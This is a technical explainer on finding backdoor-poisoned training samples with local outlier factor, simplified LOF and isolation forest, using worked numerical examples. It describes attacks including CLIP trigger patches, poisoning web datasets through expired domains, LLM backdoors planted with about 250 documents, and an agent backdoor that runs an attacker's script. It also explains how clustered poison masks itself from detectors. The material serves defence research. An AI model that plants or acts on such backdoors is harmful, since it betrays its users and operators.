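# Local outlier factor, isolation forest and local intrinsic dimensionality as detectors of poisoned training samples

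## Poisoned training samples and how an outlier score is used to find them

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model behave normally except when its input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The attacker usually alters or inserts a small number of training examples, called poisoned samples. From these, the model learns to connect the trigger with an output the attacker wants, while the clean samples keep it accurate on everything else. Ordinary testing will not expose the backdoor because ordinary test inputs do not contain the trigger.

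One way to defend a model is to search its training set for poisoned samples. The defender passes each sample through a neural network, treats the vector computed at some layer (the sample's deep features) as a point in space, and gives that point an anomaly score. Three kinds of score are common in this work. Density ratios such as local outlier factor compare the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. Isolation forest counts the random cuts needed to separate a point from the rest, and fewer cuts suggest an outlier. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from the point.

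### A patch and a caption

CLIP trains an image network and a text network together on captioned pictures from the web, without using class labels. Training moves the vector of each image towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions, which is called contrastive learning. To classify a photograph, a user compares its vector with the vectors of sentences such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

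Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, showed how to backdoor a contrastive image-text model. They overlaid a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard patch on a few training images and replaced each image's caption with one about a target of their choice. *CleanCLIP* (2023) gives the example of a patched photograph of a dog that enters the training set with a caption about bananas. The image network comes to associate the patch with bananas, so at test time the model classifies any patched image as a banana.

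Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, write the doctored image as

x′ = m ⊙ Δ + (1 − m) ⊙ x

where x is the original image, Δ the trigger pattern, ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel, and m a mask. With m equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, the patch simply covers part of the picture. A mask of 0.2 everywhere blends a faint pattern into the whole image.

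The attacker has to vary the captions because, with only one, training could match the doctored pairs by moving that caption's vector towards the images, leaving the image network unharmed. The vectors of many different banana captions are harder to move than those of the patched images, so varied captions direct the damage to the image network, as the attacker intends.

The poisoning rate of such an attack is M/(M + N) for M poisoned and N clean samples. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) excludes inputs that already belong to the target class, because classifying them as that class is correct and doesn't show that the attack worked. Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 of 3 million images, a rate of 0.01%, and reached a success rate of about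 50%. Huang and colleagues reached 100% at the same poisoning rate. The gap may arise because Huang and colleagues built their captions from the templates that CLIP users employ for classification, while Carlini and Terzis took theirs from the training set.

Published poisoning rates need careful reading because a rate can describe the whole training set or a single class. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) draw this distinction in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*. If a training set has ten equal classes and an attack poisons 1% of all samples, all of them in the target class, then 10% of that class is poisoned.

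The banana attack is a dirty-label attack because it replaces the caption, so a defender can look for a mismatch between picture and text. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, then ranked 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned, by how low a probability the classifier assigned to their labels. The top 300 contained about 20 of the poisoned images, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

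A clean-label attack leaves labels or captions unchanged. Simply adding a trigger to correctly labelled images fails, because the model can learn to recognise a bird from the rest of the picture without relying on the trigger. When Tsipras and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the success rate passed 50% for only one class. They overcame this by making the images slightly harder to recognise before adding the trigger, so that the trigger became the easier cue. Huang and colleagues adapted the attack to CLIP by putting the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned the target, and reached 95% success on the same kind of image network at a poisoning rate of 0.07%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) counts clean-label poison among the most troublesome threats because the samples lie on or near the region that legitimate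 data occupy, and so pass both label checks and simple statistical filters.

### How little poison an attacker needs

According to Carlini and Terzis, earlier clean-label backdoors needed to poison about 1% of the training data. They call it unrealistic to poison CLIP's training set at the rates that attacks on labelled data required, because an attacker would have had to alter a million images. A rate of 0.01% is more realistic because an outsider can pay to poison that much of a training set.

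Large image-caption datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain on the list lapses, anyone can register it and serve different pictures. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) reported in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M that year. Both are public datasets with hundreds of millions of images. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or at least 0.10% of COYO-700M. The buyer can't change the captions, but can choose domains whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had done this and found none.

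For language models, the number of poisoned samples may matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a trigger that made them produce gibberish. The attack worked with 250 documents at every size, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. It failed with 100 documents.

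Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a payload more dangerous than gibberish, a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on roughly 92% of prompts containing the trigger. The attack still sometimes worked with 0.0005% of the data poisoned.

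Because an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, a filter can miss many of them and still stop the attack. Removing 150 of Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, for example, would leave 100, which was too few to work. An attacker who expects a filter can plant more.

### From a training set to a ranked list

Guo and colleagues distinguish attackers who run the training from attackers who can only interfere with part of it. Outlier scores on training data are used against the second kind, who add or alter samples and then have no further influence. The defender controls training but, in the threat model of Huang and colleagues, does not know the poisoning rate, the trigger, the target, or whether any given sample is clean.

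The defender begins by training a network on the suspect data, poison included, because training makes the poison stand out. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that the signal was too weak when they ran their detector directly on pixels, but that the detector worked on the later layers of a trained network. Their explanation is that the trigger alone predicts the label, so training strengthens whatever features respond to it. Carlini and Terzis measured a similar effect in CLIP. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, two natural images typically had a similarity of about 0.1, while two images carrying the trigger patch had a similarity of 0.78.

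A defender can also save a lot of computation by using a network that someone else trained. Huang and colleagues report that pretraining took roughly 100 GPU-hours for each attack they studied, while scoring their whole training set of 2.3 million image-caption pairs took 15 minutes on four GPUs. However, if a network wasn't trained on data containing the trigger, its training wouldn't have taught it to amplify the trigger. Whichever network the defender uses for detection, they can train a different one on the cleaned data and deploy that.

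Next the defender runs every sample through the network, records its deep features, usually from one of the last layers, and chooses a reference set in which to look for each scored sample's neighbours. This set can be the whole training set, the samples that share a label, a trusted clean collection, or a random batch. Huang and colleagues consider batches of 1,024 samples. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the other 1,023 samples in a poisoned sample's batch are all clean with probability 0.9999^1023, or about 90%, so a poisoned sample will seldom have another one nearby.

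The defender then computes a score for each sample, removes the highest-scoring samples, and retrains from scratch on the rest. Retraining also tests the whole procedure, provided there is a control. In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran such a control on three image datasets. The average attack success rate fell below 1% after they removed the samples their detector flagged, but stayed between 60% and 94% when they instead removed the same number of samples from each class at random.

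### Measuring a detector before choosing a cut-off

An outlier score ranks the samples, but the defender still has to choose a threshold for flagging them. Two measures can compare scores before that choice. The AUC is the probability that a random poisoned sample scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% is chance, 100% is a perfect ranking, and 0% is a perfect ranking in reverse. The FPR at 95% TPR is the share of clean samples that the defender flags when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the poisoned ones.

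Suppose five clean samples score 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.0, and two poisoned samples score 1.6 and 3.0. The score of 3.0 is higher than all five clean scores, and 1.6 is higher than four of them. The poisoned sample therefore scores higher in nine of the ten poisoned-clean pairs, so the AUC is 90%. With only two poisoned samples, a TPR of at least 95% requires flagging both. A threshold just below 1.6 does this but also flags one of the five clean samples, the one at 2.0, so the FPR at 95% TPR is 20%.

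Neither number depends on the poisoning rate, and both can make a detector look better than it is when the rate is low. In a set of 3 million images with 300 poisoned ones, a detector with a 5% FPR at 95% TPR catches 285 poisoned images but also flags about 150,000 clean ones, so roughly one flagged image in 530 is poisoned. That is too many to inspect by hand, so the defender has to discard every flagged image, and whether this is practical depends on how much clean data can be removed without harming the model's performance.

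### The distance-from-the-mean test of 2017

The simplest outlier score is a sample's distance from the average. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested it against their own attacks on face recognition. One attack added five noisy copies of one person's photograph, labelled as somebody else, to a training set of about 600,000 images. Another blended a faint pair of glasses into ordinary faces. The defence removed the 5% of images with the greatest straight-line distance from the mean of the entire training set. It caught no poisoned samples from either attack, even though 5% of the set is far more than the few dozen images that were poisoned.

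Let the clean samples form two tight groups on a line, at −10 and +10, and put one poisoned sample at 4. The mean is close to 0, so the poisoned sample is nearer to it than any clean sample is. A filter that removes the points farthest from the mean therefore discards clean data and keeps the poison. But the poisoned sample's nearest neighbour is 6 units away, while every clean sample has neighbours very close to it. A training set of pictures with many kinds of content also forms many groups, so a picture's distance from the overall mean mostly reflects what kind of thing it shows.

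The 2017 result is weaker evidence about deep features than it looks, because Chen and colleagues appear to have measured distance between raw images. The failure could therefore come from using raw images, from the distance measure, or from both. Later work by Tran and colleagues distinguishes these causes. Within a single class, the lengths of deep-feature vectors still overlapped heavily between clean and poisoned samples, but a better-chosen statistic separated the two clearly in the same features.

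Yang and colleagues ran a related comparison using their method, SCR, which rebuilds each sample's features as a weighted average of clean samples from the same class, then measures how far the remainder points in a direction that many samples of the class share. When they scored the remainder by its length alone, the share of poisoned samples caught fell from over 99% to 70% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and to 16% and 25% on two datasets with more classes. These figures somewhat understate how well length works, because false alarms also fell, which means that the cut-off had become stricter. Even so, using deep features is not enough to make a score effective if it measures only how far a sample lies from some central estimate.

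### Class labels, a clean reference set, or neither

Detectors differ most in what they compare a sample with. If every sample has a class label, the defender can look within each class for a minority that differs from the rest. Spectral signatures (Tran and colleagues) finds the direction along which the deep features of one class vary most and removes the samples farthest out along it, given an upper bound on the number poisoned. Activation clustering, described in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), splits the last-hidden-layer features of each class into two clusters and checks, for instance by their relative size, whether one of them consists of poisoned samples.

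A trusted clean set gives the defender reference data that the attacker has not altered. This set can be small; SCR uses 30 clean samples per class, along with the class labels. In 2018, Chen and colleagues objected that some earlier defences assumed 10,000 to 60,000 verified samples for a dataset of handwritten digits. They presented activation clustering as the first method to find backdoor poison without any verified samples.

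The setting is unsupervised when the defender has neither labels nor samples known to be clean. This is the default for web-scale image-caption data. Captions are free text, so samples cannot be compared within a class, and nobody has checked a subset by hand. Huang and colleagues point out that many detectors built for labelled data cannot run under these conditions. The defender has only the geometry of the mixed set, and a score computed from it can succeed only if the neighbourhoods of poisoned samples differ measurably from those of clean ones.

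## Local outlier factor and other density-ratio scores

Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues designed the local outlier factor (*LOF*, 2000) to find unusual records in a database without labels. In one test they scored 375 players in the German football league by games played, goals per game and position. The third-strongest outlier was the only goalkeeper who had scored, and his seven goals would have been unremarkable for a forward. LOF finds cases like this because it compares each sample only with its nearest neighbours.

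### From k-distance to LOF

The k-distance of a sample is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set, not counting the sample itself. For example, suppose k is 2, five clean samples lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one poisoned sample lies at 10. The poisoned sample's two nearest neighbours are at 4 and 3, so its k-distance is 7. The clean samples at 1, 2 and 3 have a k-distance of 1, and those at 0 and 4 have a k-distance of 2.

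A large k-distance means a sample has few others nearby, so k-distance can serve as an outlier score on its own, but it is unreliable when some clean regions are denser than others. Breunig and colleagues give an example with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and a stray point just outside the tight cluster. If the stray point is closer to the tight cluster than the loose cluster's points are to one another, no distance threshold can flag it without also flagging many ordinary points in the loose cluster.

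LOF avoids this by dividing one density by another. It starts from a modified distance between a sample p and its neighbour o, the reachability distance:

reach-dist(p, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}

where d is the ordinary distance. If p is very close to o, the k-distance of o replaces the true distance, so all samples close to o count as equally far from it. This smooths out chance differences between samples in the same crowd. The local reachability density of p is the inverse of its average reachability distance to its k nearest neighbours:

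lrd(p) = 1 / mean of reach-dist(p, o) over the neighbours o of p

LOF is then the average ratio of the neighbours' densities to the sample's own:

LOF(p) = mean of lrd(o) / lrd(p) over the neighbours o of p

In the example, the poisoned sample has reachability distances of 6 and 7, which average 6.5, so its density is 1/6.5. Its neighbour at 3 is 1 away from both of its own neighbours, at 2 and 4, but the sample at 4 has a k-distance of 2 and so counts as 2 away. The average reachability distance for the neighbour at 3 is therefore 1.5. The average for the neighbour at 4 is also 1.5, so both neighbours have a density of 1/1.5. The LOF of the poisoned sample is 6.5/1.5, or about 4.3, while the clean samples score between 0.67 and 1.25.

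A sample deep inside an evenly spread cluster scores close to 1. Breunig and colleagues proved that if the largest reachability distance in a cluster is 1 + ε times the smallest, such a sample scores between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. The score of a sample outside a cluster depends on how much farther it is from its neighbours than they are from theirs. If its reachability distances are all between four and six times those of its neighbours, its LOF is between 4 and 6. Multiplying every distance by 100 would not change any score.

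### Simplified LOF

The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) drops the reachability distance and uses the inverse of k-distance as the density:

SLOF(p) = mean of k-distance(p) / k-distance(o) over the neighbours o of p

The poisoned sample at 10 has a k-distance of 7, and its neighbours at 4 and 3 have k-distances of 2 and 1. Its SLOF is the average of 7/2 and 7/1, which is 5.25. The clean samples at the ends score 2, and the other three score between 0.75 and 1.

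SLOF needs fewer neighbour searches than LOF. To score one new sample, SLOF has to find the neighbours of that sample and of each of its neighbours. LOF also needs the k-distances of the neighbours' neighbours. With k at 16, SLOF needs 17 searches and LOF up to 273. Schubert (2013), in *Generalized and Efficient Outlier Detection for Spatial, Temporal, and High-Dimensional Data Mining*, found that several published methods supposedly based on LOF build on SLOF instead, probably without their designers noticing. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose SLOF to search for backdoors in CLIP's training data.

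The simplification makes scores less stable for ordinary samples. In the example, the highest clean score is 2 under SLOF but only 1.25 under LOF. Schubert measured the same effect on artificial points spaced almost perfectly evenly, where every score should be close to 1. The highest LOF was 1.21 and the highest simplified score was 1.49. That experiment used a variant that averages the distances to all k neighbours instead of using the distance to the k-th. Schubert's thesis uses the name Simplified-LOF for both versions, so a defender comparing results from two programs should check which formula each one uses. The documentation of ELKI's *Class SimplifiedLOF*, part of an open-source data-mining toolkit, also warns of less stable results on inliers. When a defender filters a training set, this instability puts more clean samples above the cut-off.

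Neither score is a proper density estimate. *Generalized Outlier Detection with Flexible Kernel Density Estimates* (Schubert, Zimek and Kriegel, 2014) compares LOF with kernel density estimation, which adds up a small bump of fixed total weight for each data point. The corresponding bump in LOF has no fixed weight, and in the averaged version of SLOF it becomes infinitely high at distance zero. The paper concludes that the approach has little theoretical support and proposes a score based on standard density estimates instead. The heuristic has still performed well in practice. *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) reports that LOF and plain nearest-neighbour distance have repeatedly been among the top performers or recommended baselines in large comparisons.

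### When the ratio helps and when it hurts

Suppose the clean data form a tight group at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and a loose group at 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40. A poisoned sample lies at 1.4, just outside the tight group. With k = 2, its k-distance is 1.1, while every sample in the loose group has a k-distance of 5 or 10. A filter based on k-distance would therefore remove the whole loose group before the poisoned sample. But the poisoned sample's neighbours have k-distances of only 0.2 and 0.1, so its SLOF is 8.25, while no clean sample scores above 2.

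Deep features are likely to have uneven density. A web dataset may contain thousands of near-identical product photographs but only a few pictures of a rare subject, and a large k-distance for one of those few pictures is not necessarily suspicious.

If the poisoned sample is instead at 52, beyond the loose group, its k-distance is 17, well above the clean maximum of 10. Its SLOF is 2.55, not far above the clean maximum of 2, because SLOF divides by the large k-distances of its sparse neighbours. So the ratio helps detection when poison lies near dense clean data and can hurt it when poison lies near sparse clean data. A defender doesn't know in advance which case applies, and in Huang and colleagues' tests neither k-distance nor SLOF was better against every attack.

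Both scores assume that a poisoned sample has sparser surroundings than clean samples do, and SLOF makes this comparison with the sample's own neighbours. A poisoned sample in the middle of a clean cluster, with ordinary spacing around it, scores about 1 and goes undetected. Neither score distinguishes a poisoned sample from a rare clean one.

### Masking

If two more poisoned samples are added to the first example, at 10.1 and 10.2, the sample at 10 has both its nearest neighbours within 0.2, and its SLOF falls from 5.25 to 1.5. The sample at 10.1 scores 0.5, the lowest in the set. This failure, in which anomalies lie close together and make one another look normal, is called masking.

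| Sample | k = 2, one poisoned | k = 2, three poisoned | k = 4, three poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| 1 (clean) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 (clean) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 3 (clean) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 (clean) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| 10 (poisoned) | 5.25 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 10.1 (poisoned) | – | 0.50 | 1.54 |
| 10.2 (poisoned) | – | 1.50 | 1.56 |

The AUC falls from 100% with one poisoned sample to 40%, worse than chance, with three. In the second case, a defender who removes the two highest-scoring samples removes two clean ones. Kriegel, Kröger and Zimek (2009), in *Outlier Detection Techniques*, describe the same problem in clustering, where an algorithm will treat many abnormal but similar objects as a cluster of their own. This is an instance of what Olteanu, Rossi and Yger (2023), in *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection*, call a chicken-and-egg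 problem. A defender with a good model of normal data could easily find the outliers, but has to build that model from data that still contain them.

A larger k can undo the masking. Each member of a group of g samples has g − 1 neighbours within the group, so its k-distance stays inside the group until k reaches g. At k = 3, the k-distances of the three poisoned samples jump to about 6, twice the highest clean value. SLOF needs a larger k because two of each poisoned sample's three neighbours are also poisoned, and their k-distances are as large as its own, which pulls the average ratio towards 1. At k = 3, the poisoned samples score between 1.3 and 1.4, below the 1.5 of the clean samples at the ends. All three rank above every clean sample only at k = 4, and then by a small margin. The usual rule that fewer than about k poisoned samples may lie together therefore slightly overstates the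 size of group that SLOF can detect.

Breunig and colleagues used groups of 10, 35 and 500 points to show how much the choice of k matters. Points in the smallest group were strong outliers for k between 10 and 35. From k = 36, the neighbourhoods of points in the middle group began to include points from the smallest, and the two groups behaved roughly like a single group of 45. From k = 45, points in this combined group were outliers relative to the largest group. Points in the largest group scored close to 1 throughout.

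"LOF: Identifying Density-Based Local Outliers" recommends computing LOF over a range of k and ranking each sample by its highest score. The range should start at 10 or more, because smaller values can produce scores well above 1 even when the data are evenly spread. It should end at the size of the largest group that the user would count as outliers. For a defender, that size is the number of poisoned samples that lie together, which the attacker chooses. A very large k is not a safe default, because the comparison becomes less local as k grows.

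The extreme case is exact copies, as in another attack Huang and colleagues studied, which pairs a single image with many different captions. The image network gives every copy the same vector, so if the reference set contains more than k copies, their k-distances are zero and SLOF would divide zero by zero. Breunig and colleagues suggested counting only neighbours at different positions, which would treat all the copies as one point and make them detectable again. An attacker could get around this by adding a little noise to each copy, as Chen and colleagues did with their five versions of one face.

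Masking can also produce unusually low scores, such as the 0.5 at 10.1. Anderberg and colleagues note that density ratios below 1 can be regarded as anomalous too, since they indicate an unusual concentration of data, although their method flags only sparse outliers. A defender who searched for low scores would also find harmless concentrations, such as many copies of a popular photograph.

### Distances between vectors with many coordinates

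Density ratios also depend on distances in feature space being meaningful, which is not guaranteed when vectors have hundreds of coordinates or more. *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) summarises a classic result by Beyer and colleagues on this problem, known as distance concentration. As the number of dimensions increases, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest, and nearest-neighbour search becomes meaningless.

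Suppose every sample coordinate is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. With m coordinates, the average distance between two samples is about √(2m), but the standard deviation of that distance stays close to 1 however large m is. Distances typically vary by about 23% of their average with 10 coordinates, but by only 2.2% with 1,000. All k-distances are then nearly the same, so their ratios are close to 1 and small random differences decide the ranking. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) similarly concludes that once the gap between the nearest and farthest documents collapses, slight noise can change which ones a vector search system retrieves.

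This calculation assumes that every coordinate varies independently, which isn't true of deep features. If samples with 10 independent coordinates are rotated into a space with 1,000, every vector has 1,000 coordinates, but the distances don't change and still vary by 23%. This variation depends on the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe how the data vary. Anderberg and colleagues argue that intrinsic dimension explains most of the difficulties people blame on high dimension, and that it is often much smaller than the number of coordinates. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) likewise describes high-dimensional data as lying on or near a surface of low dimension.

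Vector databases search learned representations efficiently every day, which would be hard to explain if all distances were nearly equal. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) calls the reasons for this success surprisingly unexplored and proves that certain kinds of vector search remain stable under stated conditions. Contrastive training probably helps, because it places matching items close together. For vectors of length 1, the similarities that Carlini and Terzis measured in CLIP correspond to a distance of about 1.34 between two natural images and 0.66 between two images with the trigger patch. The patch roughly halves the distance, a much larger difference than the 2.2% variation in the independent case.

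Distances in CLIP's features contain information about the trigger, but they also show that the poisoned images lie close together, which is the condition for masking. Huang and colleagues describe the poisoned images as tightly clustered and far from the clean data. Whether a density score detects them depends on how many are in the reference set.

Intrinsic dimension also affects what SLOF measures. In m dimensions, the density around a sample is proportional to k divided by the m-th power of its k-distance. SLOF leaves out the exponent, so it compares distances rather than densities. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) puts an exponent back.

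### The cost of finding neighbours

Finding the neighbours takes most of the computing time. The direct method measures the distance between every pair of samples, which is about 2.6 trillion distances for the 2.3 million images that Huang and colleagues scored. Ten times as many images would require a hundred times as many distances. Once a program has stored each sample's neighbours, it can compute all the LOF or SLOF scores in a few passes through the list, so SLOF's advantage of needing fewer searches matters mainly when a program scores samples one at a time.

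The traditional way to speed up the neighbour search is a tree-shaped index that lets a program skip distant parts of the data. For n samples, it can reduce the number of steps from order n² to order n log n. Breunig and colleagues found that their index worked very well in 2 and 5 dimensions but deteriorated in 10 and 20, so it would be of little use for deep features. Another option is to accept approximate neighbours. Schubert reports that this makes the running time nearly proportional to the number of samples, with little loss in the quality of the outlier scores.

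Huang and colleagues used a simpler shortcut, taking random batches as reference sets, which reduces the number of distances to compute from 2.6 trillion to about 1.2 billion. A smaller reference set reduces the contrast between near and far neighbours. However, *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) found that in high dimensions this contrast grows very slowly with the size of the dataset, so batching may not reduce it much.

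Batching also widens each image's neighbourhood. Each batch contains about one in 2,250 of the images, so the 16th-nearest neighbour in a batch corresponds to roughly the 36,000th in the full dataset. Batching protects against masking by splitting up the poisoned samples, but it also splits up small groups of clean images. If a dataset has 200 pictures of a rare bird, a batch will usually contain at most one of them, and that picture can look as isolated as a poisoned one.

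## Isolation forest

An isolation forest gives a sample a high score if a few random cuts separate it from other samples. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, proposed it as an alternative to building a profile of normal data and looking for samples that don't fit. The method uses no distances or densities, so a defender doesn't have to search for neighbours. It relies on anomalies being "few and different", a phrase from the follow-up article *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2012).

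### From random cuts to a score

Isolation forest builds many random trees. For each tree, it draws a random subsample of the data, typically 256 samples, and picks one feature at random (for deep features, one coordinate of the vector). It then picks a random value between the subsample's minimum and maximum for that feature and splits the samples at that value. It splits each side in the same way, with a new random feature and value each time, until every sample is alone or the tree reaches a height limit. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) gives this limit as the base-2 logarithm of the subsample size, rounded up, which is 8 for 256 samples.

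To score a sample, the program runs it down each tree and counts the cuts along the way. This count is the path length, h(x). If the path ends at the height limit with several samples still together, the program adds an estimate of the further cuts needed to separate them. For a group of n samples the estimate is

c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

where H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, or roughly ln(i) + 0.577. For five samples c is about 2.6, so a sample that ends up in a group of five after eight cuts has a path length of about 10.6.

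The same formula gives the average path length to expect in a whole tree, which the score uses as a yardstick:

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)]/c(n))

Here E[h(x)] is the sample's average path length over the trees, and n is the subsample size. For n = 256, c is about 10.2, so a sample with an average path length of 10.2 scores 0.5, and one with an average path length of 4 scores about 0.76. Scores approach 1 only as the average path length approaches zero.

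In the earlier example, the clean samples are at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the poisoned sample is at 10. If every tree uses all six samples, the first cut has a 60% chance of falling between 4 and 10, which isolates the poisoned sample. The poisoned sample's average path length is 1.48 cuts, while the clean samples average between 2.68 and 3.75. Since c(6) is 2.9, the poisoned sample scores 0.70 and the clean ones score between 0.41 and 0.53.

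An isolation forest compares a gap with the range of the samples left at each split, whereas LOF compares it with the spacing of nearby samples. In the example with a tight clean group near 0, a loose clean group from 20 to 40 and a poisoned sample at 1.4, the forest ranks the poisoned sample as more anomalous than every clean sample except the one at 40, for an AUC of 90%. SLOF reached 100% on the same example, and plain k-distance only 50%.

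The forest also takes little compute to run. Building a tree uses only 256 samples, and scoring a sample takes at most eight comparisons of single numbers per tree. For the 2.3 million images that Huang and colleagues scored, a forest of 300 trees would need at most 5.5 billion comparisons. The direct neighbour search needs 2.6 trillion distances, each involving every coordinate.

Isolation forest became popular long before its theory was developed. *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) describes the method's statistical properties as little understood. It derives a formula for the score in the limit of infinitely many trees and proves that the method is effective at detecting geometrically isolated points. This suggests the method can detect a lone poisoned sample far from all other data, but poisoned samples often lie close together.

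### How subsampling limits masking

Adding poisoned samples at 10.1 and 10.2 to the first example causes masking in isolation forest too. The poisoned samples' average paths lengthen to between 2.94 and 3.46 cuts, and the clean sample at 0, with an average path of 2.70 cuts, now has the highest score. The AUC falls from 100% to 73%, which is still better than the 40% for SLOF with k = 2. Isolation forest does better because one cut in the wide gap separates all three poisoned samples from the clean ones, and only a few more cuts separate them from each other.

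When a group of poisoned samples is large, most of the cuts needed to isolate one of them go to separating it from the others in the group. Suppose 6,000 samples in a training set of 600,000 are poisoned, and two cuts separate all of them from the clean data. In a tree built from the full set, isolating one of them would take about c(6,000), or 16.6, further cuts. The total of 18.6 is not far below the average path of 25.8 for a tree of that size, so the sample would score only 0.61.

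A random subsample of 256 from the same data contains two or three poisoned samples on average. If it contains three, isolating one takes the same two cuts plus about 1.7 more. The total of 3.7 is well below the yardstick of 10.2, so the score rises to 0.78. Subsampling helps because it shrinks the poisoned group without bringing it closer to the clean data. It also thins out clean samples near an anomaly, which would otherwise make the anomaly harder to isolate, a problem known as swamping. *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* credits subsampling with handling both effects.

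With SLOF, the defender has to choose k based on how many poisoned samples lie together. In an isolation forest, the number of poisoned samples in each tree depends on the poisoning rate and the subsample size, so a larger dataset with the same poisoning rate does not increase masking.

A subsample can contain no poisoned samples. Cuts only fall within the range of the subsample, so a tree built from the clean samples at 0 to 4 has no cut between 4 and 10. A poisoned sample at 10 would follow the same path as the clean sample at 4 and get the same score from that tree. At a poisoning rate of 1%, about 8% of subsamples contain no poisoned samples. At 0.01%, about 97% contain none, so a poisoned sample can stand out only if its values are extreme or unusually combined compared with the clean data.

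### Cutting one coordinate at a time

Each cut uses a single feature and so runs parallel to a coordinate axis. Hariri and colleagues showed that this distorts scores even in two dimensions. In a round cloud of points centred on the origin, far more cuts pass near (4, 0) than near (3, 3), so two clear outliers at these points can get very different scores. If the data form two clusters, at (0, 10) and (10, 0), the empty regions around (0, 0) and (10, 10) get low scores, as if they contained clusters too. A poisoned sample in one of these "ghost" regions would look normal because each of its coordinates is common and only the combination is unusual.

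Their extended isolation forest makes each cut at a random angle. It draws a random direction n and a random point p within the range of the data, and sends a sample x to one side if (x − p) · n ≤ 0 and to the other side otherwise. On the two clusters, with 200 anomalies added to 2,000 normal points, this raised the AUC from 86.9% to 99.9%. The gains on real datasets were smaller, from 71.4% to 77.8% on satellite data and from 85.9% to 86.2% on mammography data. The paper also reports a large gain on a forest-cover dataset, but the figures are identical to those for an artificial sine curve, which suggests a copying error. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the extended forest did slightly worse than the standard one on forest-cover data, with an AUC of 87.2% against 88.8%.

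Isolation forest can miss a trigger whose signal is spread over many coordinates of the deep features, because each of its cuts uses only one coordinate. If a trigger shifts each of 512 coordinates by a quarter of a standard deviation, ordinary variation hides the shift on any single coordinate. The combined shift is 0.25 × √512, or about 5.7 standard deviations, which would be easy to detect along the right direction.

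Random angles don't solve this problem, because a random direction in 512 dimensions is nearly always almost perpendicular to the shift. If the clean data vary equally in every direction, the typical shift along a random direction is again a quarter of a standard deviation. The shift is easier to detect if the clean data have a low intrinsic dimension. If they vary in only 10 directions and the trigger moves samples perpendicular to all of them, the typical shift along a random direction is about 1.8 times the clean standard deviation. Spectral signatures, by contrast, can find the direction of the shift if there are enough poisoned samples.

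*Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) describes a version in which the user can make cuts across some features more common than others. This could help a defender who knew which coordinates the trigger affected, but a defender in the unsupervised setting doesn't know this.

Cuts at an angle are still straight, and isolating some anomalies requires curved cuts. Xu and colleagues give the example of anomalies in the middle of a ring of normal points, which no single straight cut can separate from the ring. Their deep isolation forest passes the data through 50 small neural networks with random, untrained weights and builds six ordinary trees on the output of each. A straight cut in a network's output can correspond to a curved cut in the original data, and some of the 50 networks may happen to place the anomalies where they are easy to isolate. The score also accounts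 for a sample's distance from each cut, since a small distance suggests that the cut went through a dense region.

The deep forest averaged an AUC of 92.5% on ten tabular datasets, compared with 83.6% for the standard forest. The extended forest averaged 88.8% on nine of them and ran out of memory on the tenth, which had 139,352 features. When Xu and colleagues raised the share of anomalies in the training data from zero to 10%, most methods became less accurate, but the deep forest generally lost less accuracy than the others. The datasets contain anomalies such as network intrusions and card fraud but no backdoor poison, so the results only suggest that the variants might help a defender.

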